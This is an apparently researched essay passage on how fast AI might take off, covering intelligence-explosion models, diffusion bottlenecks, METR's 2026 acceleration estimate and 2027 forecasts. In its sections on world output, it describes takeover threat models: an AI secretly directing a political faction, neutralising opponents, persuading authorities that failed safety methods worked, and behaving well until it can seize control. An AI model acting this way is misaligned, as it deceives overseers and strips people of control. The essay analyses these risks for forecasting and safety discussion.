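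Neither path contains a jump. On the accelerating path, the second doubling takes 2.4 months less than the first, and the reduction is smaller for every later doubling. By AI Impacts' measure, even a moderate discontinuity has to be ten years ahead of trend. After the whole 54 months, AI would be only about five and a half years ahead of the original yearly doubling, so a test for sudden jumps would miss this explosion.

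If the accelerating path continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. As far as Ord knows, nobody in the field thinks AI will become infinitely capable. Such an equation may accurately describe growth through a thousandfold or millionfold improvement, then fail as software approaches some limit.

### What Forethought found

Forethought estimated r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, the median efficiency gain was about 28% a year over several decades. American programming jobs and computer science degrees, a rough stand-in for research effort, grew by about 7% a year, so r is about 4. Forethought warns readers to be especially sceptical of this figure. For image recognition, where the records are better, it estimates r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

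They then raised their estimates of r. Better training methods combine with other improvements, such as running models faster, and including these might double r. Measures of efficiency also don't count new abilities, which might double r again. Their overall guess was about 1 to 4. But the data come from years in which researchers had more and more chips to experiment with, so they lowered the guess to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips.

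That range includes 1, so we can't tell from the study whether an explosion would happen. The two ends of the range have very different consequences. Forethought roughly guesses that software efficiency would be doubling every month or two soon after AI takes over all AI research. The following table starts with a two-month doubling and assumes λ is 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
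|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 170 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 100% | 20 months |
| 1.4 | 82% | 9.6 months |
| 2 | 71% | 6.6 months |

Even at 0.5, the first three doublings take 14 months, compared with 18 at the current rate of one every six months. The fourth then takes 16 months and the fifth 32, and progress fizzles out. Forethought makes a similar point that even if an explosion fails, AI that can already do all AI research could first improve for about a year at roughly today's overall pace.

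r can't stay above 1 forever, because it must fall to zero at the level where further research brings no improvement. The authors see no reason for that level to be only slightly above human ability, since people are presumably just the first animals clever enough to do science. They conclude that an explosion with a fixed number of chips is at least decently likely. This is a fair reading of their estimates, but their adjustments for new abilities and for fixed chips are guesses, and each is large enough to move r across 1.

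### Experiments need chips

The equation includes only thinking. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training models, and a fixed number of chips can run only so many tests. More chips may even have caused much of the past progress that people credit to better ideas. Some algorithms work only at a large scale, so every increase in computing power gave researchers new discoveries that were easy to make. With a fixed number of chips, they would get no more of these.

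Forethought has several replies. Better software lets each experiment use less computation, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Millions of AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before running them and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. Some improvements, such as better instructions or software tools around a model, don't need large experiments.

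These replies show that research wouldn't stop, but not how fast it would go. In Davidson's model of the economy, which has a similar bottleneck, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stay the same. If research worked like this, a laboratory that added millions of AI researchers would get roughly a fourfold speed-up at first, and after that progress would depend on how much more each improvement let it do with the same chips. Forethought regards the question as open and suggests checking whether past advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, depended on new hardware.

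### Training runs take months

Training the most powerful models takes months, and a successor can't start work until its training ends. But Forethought argues that developers can use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. If training takes two months and becomes 30 times as efficient, they can cut it to about 20 days and still put ten times as much effective computation into the model. If every run is shorter than the last, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it.

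Ord calls the time needed for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". He proves that, however much each generation improves, capability can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a minimum, as Ord thinks it almost certainly does, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, and each adds a limited amount. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, but they improve only a small part of the system. Designing better training takes months, and developing the next kind of chip-making machine takes decades.

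This rules out the vertical line on the graph, but a takeoff can be fast without one. If every generation takes two months and is twice as efficient as the last, software improves 64-fold in a year. If the gain per generation also grows, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed generation time. Ord thinks the most plausible course is an acceleration while machines replace people in the loop, followed by a very fast but steady exponential, and finally a plateau.

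Long training runs also mean that customers, regulators and outside researchers can see larger and larger steps even when progress inside the laboratory is smooth. This effect matters more for the distinction between gradual and sudden progress. Suppose a company on the accelerating path releases a model every six months. Its first release is about 1.4 times as efficient as the software it started with. By the time of the tenth doubling, each release is nearly eight times as efficient as the last. Ord lists these growing steps among the dangers, because the public gets no chance to learn from the problems that AI of intermediate ability would have caused.

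### Returns diminish

Since the equation already includes diminishing returns, the disagreement is about how strong they are. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam estimates from the best current data that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, still expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology.

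If his measure of strength corresponds to r, the loop's r is now about 0.1 to 0.2, far below the bottom of Forethought's range. At 0.2, each doubling would take 16 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two months, the second would take almost three years and the third almost 43 years.

The economics blogger Noah Smith summarises Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). According to OpenAI's data, AI can automate only short pieces of research. Each gain in AI's ability adds less speed than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam sees no sign that progress is accelerating. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that it has sped up, but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

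Whenever β is above zero, research effort has to grow exponentially to keep progress steady, even in worlds that explode, so the need for more effort doesn't rule out an explosion. If r is 1.4, for example, effort has to double for every 1.4 doublings of software. But once AI does the research, the workforce doubles every time software does, which is faster than it needs to grow. Evidence that the required effort grows faster than software improves would count against an explosion. Naam and the two economists think the evidence points that way, while Forethought's older data mostly point the other way.

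Naam's estimate also describes a loop in which people still do much of the research. If AI did nine-tenths of research instantly and people did the last tenth at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Automating the last tenth would remove that limit. So the loop could look weak until shortly before it became strong, but this is no reason to think r is above 1. Naam says he could be wrong and that we need better data. Some came in November, when METR attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI (discussed in a later section).

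Lambert (2026) shares his doubts, arguing in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, even though he expects a year or more of rapid progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, yet both think their disagreement is modest.

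Progress can also be fast without an explosion. Ord considers a case where AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grows. The curve has the same shape as before, with no runaway feedback and no jump, but each year brings a decade's worth of progress. Naam's objections, if they are right, rule out growth that feeds on itself, but they are much weaker against a large, one-time increase in the speed of research, which could be enough to make a gradual takeoff short.

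### Research taste is hard to train

All this assumes that AI can do every part of AI research. Recent models have improved mainly through training on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. No program can easily check research taste, the judgment about which questions are worth asking and which results matter.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research depends less on asking powerful questions and finding new fields than people suppose. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) notes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord had written that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved the problem without being able to do either.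 Mathematicians care mostly about understanding, so they value one new theory more than a long list of solved problems, whereas AI companies mostly want a method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel therefore expects AI's capacity for long, well-defined searches that draw on broad knowledge to be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

His example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has told him how people could have invented it two years earlier, since many already knew about attention, the technique at its centre. If that is right, one of the field's most important advances could have come sooner if someone had combined existing ideas. This is only one case, though, and it is much easier to see which ideas belong together after someone has combined them.

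In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader of his essay who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what he had described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But GPT-6 is also far better than GPT-3 at basically everything. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between those two models, which took about six years. AI that is good mainly at AI research could produce AI that is good at most things.

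Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define a score before anyone can improve it. She thinks that turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't cheat on is most of the work of building AGI, and that Patel had skipped it by saying AI would automate the data. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could also train a model only on texts written before 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity. He added that better learning methods usually help with much more than the task they were invented for. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating images.

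The second part of this reply is better than the first. Predicting unseen text is the easiest of his measures to check, but the advance from GPT-4o to o3 barely showed on that kind of test, so an AI working only to reduce its prediction error could have missed it. His other tests are harder to game but narrower, since a system could become very good at new video games without getting any better at choosing research projects.

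Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do this without expertise in any other field, so an AI with the same skills could probably do it too. This answers Wu's objection for pretraining, but her objection is stronger for the later stages of training, where developers have to build tasks and decide what counts as doing them well. The comparison doesn't cover that work.

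## Fast progress in the laboratory, slow change in the economy

Suppose an AI company automates its own research and makes ten years of progress in one. Its models would be far better by the end of the year, while hospitals, building sites and tax offices might work much as they did at the start. Forecasters could therefore call the same takeoff fast or slow, depending on whether they measure AI's abilities or its effect on the economy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson uses "capabilities takeoff" for how quickly AI's abilities improve around AGI and "impact takeoff" for how quickly its effect on the world grows.

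Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages. Someone builds a system with a given ability, then companies put it into widely used products, and later it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### What people measure

| Quantity | What it can show | What it can miss |
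|---|---|---|
| AI ability | Progress inside a laboratory, before outsiders use the system | Whether the ability is any use outside the test |
| Speed of AI research | Whether AI is speeding up its own improvement | Most of the evidence, which companies keep private |
| Speed of physical technology | Whether AI is producing new machines, materials and weapons | An explosion still confined to software |
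| World output | How far AI has changed ordinary production | Who controls the economy, and anything not yet on sale |
| Power to act against human wishes | How close people are to losing control | Nobody can measure it directly, and an AI might hide it |

Test scores can rise a long way before an ability becomes useful. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the score is very weak evidence of whether AI can practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject. Preparing a legal filing takes judgment and has no single right answer, so it is much harder to score. Automating that work would change the profession far more than passing the exam does.

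The speed of AI research is hard to judge, even for the people doing it. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed. Sarma and colleagues add that AI could take over more and more of the research just to keep progress at its existing pace.

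People worried about AI most want to know about its power to act against human wishes, but an AI planning to take control would have strong reason to behave well beforehand. Forecasters therefore look for an indirect measure, and many have used world economic output since Christiano's 2018 essay.

### Kokotajlo's case against world output

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come when a dangerous system is released, when its training finishes, or years before that, if things have already gone badly wrong because of weaker systems. It will probably be a period rather than a single day.

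AI's abilities would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different abilities and follow after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together therefore has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match. Kokotajlo thought the point of no return could easily come years before growth accelerates, though he accepted that it could also come years afterwards. He clarified in a comment that by accelerated growth he meant about 9% a year or more.

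He gave several reasons why output might lag. To replace workers throughout the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but an AI that secretly directs a political faction could be worth using even at a million dollars a day, because the faction needs only one. Raising world output also means designing products and robots, testing them and building factories, which could take longer than seizing power. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market. Yudkowsky pointed out that regulation could also delay AI products until AI is powerful enough to get around it.

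Kokotajlo argued that an AI could win without conquering anything if it could neutralise its opponents, who in 2020 were mostly a small group of researchers writing blog posts. If the method meant to make the AI safe had failed, the AI would only have to persuade the authorities that the method had worked, and many important people would already be saying so. This is presumably harder now that many more people are watching.

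His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. But world output was still on roughly its old trend, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Christiano had once compared slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years.

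Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on this analogy and took seriously an objection to it from Christiano. But the analogy does show a weakness of output as a measure. World output is a total, so it need not change when one group takes land, ships and mines from another. World output would be just as poor a guide to whether people or machines were in charge.

### The same inventions, slow or fast

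In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, takeoff is slow in every way he cares about, yet output accelerates suddenly. Weaker but profitable AI alarms everyone well before dangerous AI arrives. But new technology takes years to spread, and by the time companies have deployed the early robots and self-driving cars widely enough to affect growth, far more powerful technology is also ready. Growth therefore jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period at 30% in between.

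A delay alone would not have this effect. Suppose AI produces three waves of technology, in 2028, 2030 and 2032, that can raise world growth to 10%, 30% and 300% a year respectively.

| Invented | Growth it makes possible | Reaches the economy if every wave takes five years | Reaches the economy if the waves take five, three and one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 2033 | 2033 |
| 2030 | 30% | 2035 | 2033 |
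| 2032 | 300% | 2037 | 2033 |

If every wave of technology takes five years to come into use, output grows by 10% a year for two years and then 30% a year for two more. Output slightly more than doubles over those four years, before the first one-year doubling starts in 2037, so the takeoff is slow by the economic definition. If later waves spread faster, all three arrive in 2033 and the takeoff is fast. The inventions and their dates are the same in both cases, so the label depends only on whether later waves spread fast enough to catch up with earlier ones.

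Kokotajlo's other scenario reverses the labels. A government requisitions the country's main computing centres and, with a leading company, builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, so the point of no return passes quickly. But it is too expensive to transform the economy, and it needs time to get more computing power and overcome the restrictions on it. Output therefore accelerates gradually enough to count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, although people lost control near the beginning.

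Kokotajlo proposed defining slow takeoff by five conditions that hold before the point of no return: there are smaller failures to learn from, the important AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried about the risk, progress is spread across many projects, and the world has already become strange. He admitted that this definition was imprecise. The conditions are worth forecasting, but they define "slow" poorly because a takeoff could meet some and not others, and none of them is about time. The word would again combine several separate claims, as "hard takeoff" did in 2008.

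A later proposal distinguished "economic" from "atomic" takeoff. In an economic takeoff, AI causes rapid, transformative growth. In an atomic takeoff, it does something physically drastic, such as releasing an engineered virus, destroying every computer chip it doesn't control or building a vast structure around the sun to collect energy. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect an atomic takeoff eventually. Christiano thinks an economic one will probably come first, while Yudkowsky thinks it might not. These terms describe their disagreement better than "slow" and "fast" do, because they name the two events whose order is in dispute.

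### What output is still good for

Christiano discussed the 2020 essay with Kokotajlo and was not convinced. He still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because he thought companies would develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier ones. They could then deploy a system widely, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better one existed.

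His reply compares how often better models appear with how long companies take to put them to work. If a substantially better model appears every two years and companies need six months to adopt it, each generation affects output before the next arrives. If better models appear every four months and companies need a year, three generations go by before the first has had its full effect. Faster AI research makes the second case more likely unless adoption speeds up too.

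Output also has practical advantages over the other measures. Statistical offices in most countries already estimate it, without needing any AI company's cooperation. It is also harder to fake than a test result. Developers can train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, but faking a doubling of world output would require inventing sales, wages and tax receipts all over the world. The choice of prices can distort the figures, but if the world economy were growing by 20% a year, the growth would be obvious anyway.

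This defence is limited, because ordinary growth is weak evidence that AI hasn't become powerful, even though very fast growth would be strong evidence that it had. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports the rise in American productivity over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Sarma and colleagues mention that in February 2026 OpenAI described a new model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Someone who saw only the productivity figure would not have known this was happening.

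### Years of progress per calendar year

In February 2026, Cotra proposed a measure that falls between test scores and output. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in fields of physical technology such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years' worth of progress would then happen in each calendar year, judged by the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced those fields over the past 20 years.

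She compares three scenarios. In the fast one, automating AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, which then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. In the slow one, AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but the feedback loop doesn't get going until machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. The acceleration is therefore more gradual, and outsiders see physical changes before AI can do all of a scientist's work, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years. In the third, AI makes research modestly faster, or only prevents it from slowing down, and there is no takeoff.

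Constant rates simplify her curves but give a sense of the differences. The rates below are illustrative.

| Years of progress per calendar year | Time from 2028 to the technology otherwise due in 2100 | What a six-month lead is worth | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60 years | 7 months of progress | No takeoff |
| 10 | 7 years | 5 years of progress | Slow |
| 200 | 4 months | 100 years of progress | Fast |

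Cotra thinks this quantity explains many other disagreements. The first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on everyone else if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, but it couldn't if the lead in weapons were only seven months. The case for slowing AI down also depends on this quantity, because a delay is worth much more if it gives people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before they face that of 2200.

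Her measure is closer than output to what people fear, since a new weapon matters before it adds anything to consumption. It is fairly easy to apply in a field with a steady trend. If batteries had been storing 5% more energy per kilogram each year and then improved by 28% in one year, that year would count as about five years of progress. For something with no earlier trend, such as molecular nanotechnology, someone has to guess how long people would have taken to invent it. On the fast view, physical technology barely speeds up during the intelligence explosion in software, so the measure would stay near 1 in the months when a warning would be most useful.

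### Atoms, institutions and habit

Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI could cause human extinction really hold the third view. One of her examples is the economist Tyler Cowen's estimate that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen called this estimate "very much a guess". New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a later keynote in which he expected growth to rise from about 2% to about 2.5%. After thirty years, that would make the economy 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. Cowen calls this a slow take-off, but it would not count as a takeoff by Barnett's 30% threshold or on Cotra's curves.

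He says that he is as optimistic about AI models as the average person he hears from, but he expects everything that has to work alongside them to slow their effect on the economy. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes him as saying that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you". If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, for example, the number of new drugs still depends on how quickly regulators approve them. Sectors that improve slowly also tend to become a larger share of the economy, and many of them are part of government or depend on government money.

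Cowen also uses the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the level of the whole team. In a common version, the quality of a product depends on every step going right. Suppose AI does nine steps, each with 95% reliability, and a person does the tenth with 90%. The product comes out right 57% of the time. If the AI improves to 99.9% per step, this rises to 89%, but a perfect AI would raise it only to 90%. After that, colleagues and customers would hardly notice further improvement in the AI.

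Narayanan and Kapoor make the most thorough case for slow diffusion. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that each has its own speed limit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through the same kind of feedback loop, but they took over two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades.

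Electricity is the standard precedent. Edison's first central power station opened in 1882, but according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* (2025), electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920. Putting electric motors into old factories brought little benefit until owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed people. The article nevertheless forecasts that AI will add 3% to 9% to annual growth in the near future, probably toward the lower end, which is at least six times Cowen's figure.

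Other forecasts are even further apart. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which comes to about 0.12% of additional growth a year, with Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that the economy could be growing by 30% a year by the end of the decade.

### When the last bottlenecks go

Economists have modeled the bottleneck argument. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. Even so, growth in the model stays slow as long as some tasks depend on people, because a lot of one kind of work can't make up for too little of another.

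A simple case shows how long this can last and how it might end. Suppose making anything requires every task in fixed proportions, AI does each automated task for free, and workers move to the tasks that remain. If people still do half the tasks, each of those tasks has twice as many workers, so output is twice what it was before automation. If they do a tenth, output is ten times as high. Now suppose AI takes over one more percentage point of all tasks every year.

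| Tasks already automated | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 25% |
| 98% | 100% |

For half a century, growth stays at or below Cowen's 2%, and anyone who looked at the economy would conclude that AI was a normal technology. Growth reaches 100% in the ninety-ninth year, although automation never speeds up. So bottlenecks are a good reason to expect ordinary growth while people still do a large share of the work, but we can infer little from them about what happens when that share is nearly gone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people's share will never get that small, because people will move on to new tasks that don't exist yet. People did so after every earlier technology, but none of those technologies could also learn the new tasks.

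Most economists seem to expect the bottlenecks to last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers and runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all industrial and household tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was growth of about 3.5% a year, at which the economy takes twenty years to double. Their main forecast was 2.5%.

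The economists cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and the time it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030. They are less convincing for 2050, which in the rapid scenario is twenty years after robots have learned to do the building. The economists were unsure themselves, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 under that scenario ran from 1% to 7%. Even 7% is too slow to double output in four years.

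### Would a superintelligence wait?

The investor Sarah Guo and Chris Painter of METR debated this in June 2026. Painter replied to the diffusion argument that true superintelligence would not be held back by the ordinary pace of adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe the reasoning behind this kind of reply, which is that a sufficiently capable system could adapt itself to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems holding up its own deployment. The history of technologies that spread only as people worked out how to use them may, on this reasoning, be a poor guide.

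The reply is stronger against some obstacles than others. Habit is the easiest to overcome, because a new company staffed by AI doesn't have to change anyone's way of working. Institutions are harder. A drug needs approval however clever its inventor is, and this would slow the AI down unless it could persuade the regulator or was willing to ignore the law. Physical processes are the hardest, because concrete has to set and a trial of a drug's long-term effects takes a long time whoever designed the drug. A superintelligence could find ways to avoid some of these steps, but nobody knows how many.

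Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment. Kokotajlo's scenarios challenge this premise. An AI deployed only to direct a political faction could do enormous harm without appearing in any adoption figures. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, so part of their disagreement with Painter is about what AI can become. The diffusion argument is persuasive about how quickly AI will raise output, but it is much less reassuring about whether a few people using AI, or a single AI system, could take control before output rises.

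Sarma and colleagues treat rapid progress in ability with slow diffusion as a distinct case, and note that some people find it particularly worrying because outsiders would see little until a company decided to release what it had. In the opposite case, businesses adopt modest improvements so quickly that the economy changes a great deal without any leap in ability. The best evidence about which is happening would be AI companies' internal records of how much of their research AI does and how much it speeds that research up. Companies keep most of these records private, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share them with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium.

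## The forecasts of late 2026 under each definition

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to some of its private records. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Within two weeks, several forecasters had said there was a sizeable chance that AI would surpass the best human experts by the end of 2027. That forecast is specific enough to test against every definition of slow and fast takeoff.

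### How METR measured the speed-up

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) traces the factor of two to METR's analysis of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the latest year contained roughly two years of progress at the old pace.

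Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the factor to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The team also examined data on training compute and staffing, read employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though they thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

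Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can argue about the slope of the benchmark scores, but they have to take on trust METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, because METR's reasons for it are among the redacted parts. METR accepted no payment for the work, which makes the estimate easier to trust, but METR itself calls it substantially uncertain.

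### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on how much computation goes into training it and how well the software uses that computation. If the two used to contribute equally to progress and only software has sped up, software must now be improving three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better software also takes chips as well as researchers' labour, because new ideas have to be tested. If labour and chips matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so the researchers must be working four to nine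 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and after allowing for this Cotra arrives at about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra compares their situation to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

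Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI accounts for so much of the faster progress. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that if Anthropic's experimental computation grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's contribution.

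He also thinks the staff's own estimates are far too high. METR's 2025 trial is a good reason for suspicion, since programmers in it believed AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. If AI made every Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. That figure assumes that research speed rises with the square root of headcount, so a sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times as many people. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI rather than GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

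With a speed-up of that size, AI's help would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Multiplying this by the 1.24 from extra experiments gives about 1.4, which is within METR's range even though AI is the smaller cause. Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher. The OpenAI survey also compares frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so it leaves out what GPT-5.2 was already contributing.

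Tadepalli's point about experiments is serious because the cause of the speed-up matters more for a takeoff than its size. If AI caused it, better AI should speed research up further. If it came mostly from extra chips, whether it continues depends on how many more chips Anthropic can buy.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, revised its forecast dates on 10 November, mainly because of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually every task and can automate all white-collar work.

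All the authors now think that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development down, although the authors urge companies to do so. This assumption could change the numbers a great deal. For example, if the chance of arrival is 50% without a slowdown and close to zero with one, and a slowdown is 40% likely, the overall chance is about 30%.

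The first milestone is also weaker than it may sound. Suppose a company's human researchers alone make one unit of progress a month, its AI alone makes 1.1, and together they make four. The AI qualifies as a superhuman researcher, yet dismissing the people would slow progress by about 72%. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) quotes her own stricter definition of full automation, under which dismissing the technical staff slows progress by less than 25%. She warns that when people expect a milestone within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time to reach it.

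To get from METR's figures to a date, Lifland and colleagues first estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster, which is close to METR's factor of 2 raised to the power of 0.8. Their existing simulation generates many possible futures, and they kept only those that matched METR's figures. In futures where AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later, because those futures accelerate less steeply.

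Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI automates pointed to late 2027. Extrapolating the staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration from automation, so the 2027 forecast does not depend entirely on an intelligence explosion.

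The forecast depends heavily on the 1.7, however. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The group has several hypotheses about why its model was wrong but has not settled on one. If METR's factor were 1.3, the bottom of its range, rather than 2, the same calculation would put AI's part at about 1.2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A result of 1.2 falls within that range, so there would have been much less reason to revise anything.

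### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay supplied the best-known definition of slow takeoff, gave his forecast in an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three on the current path, if developers do not slow down. He thought the risk of AI taking over in that year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that would slow them. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

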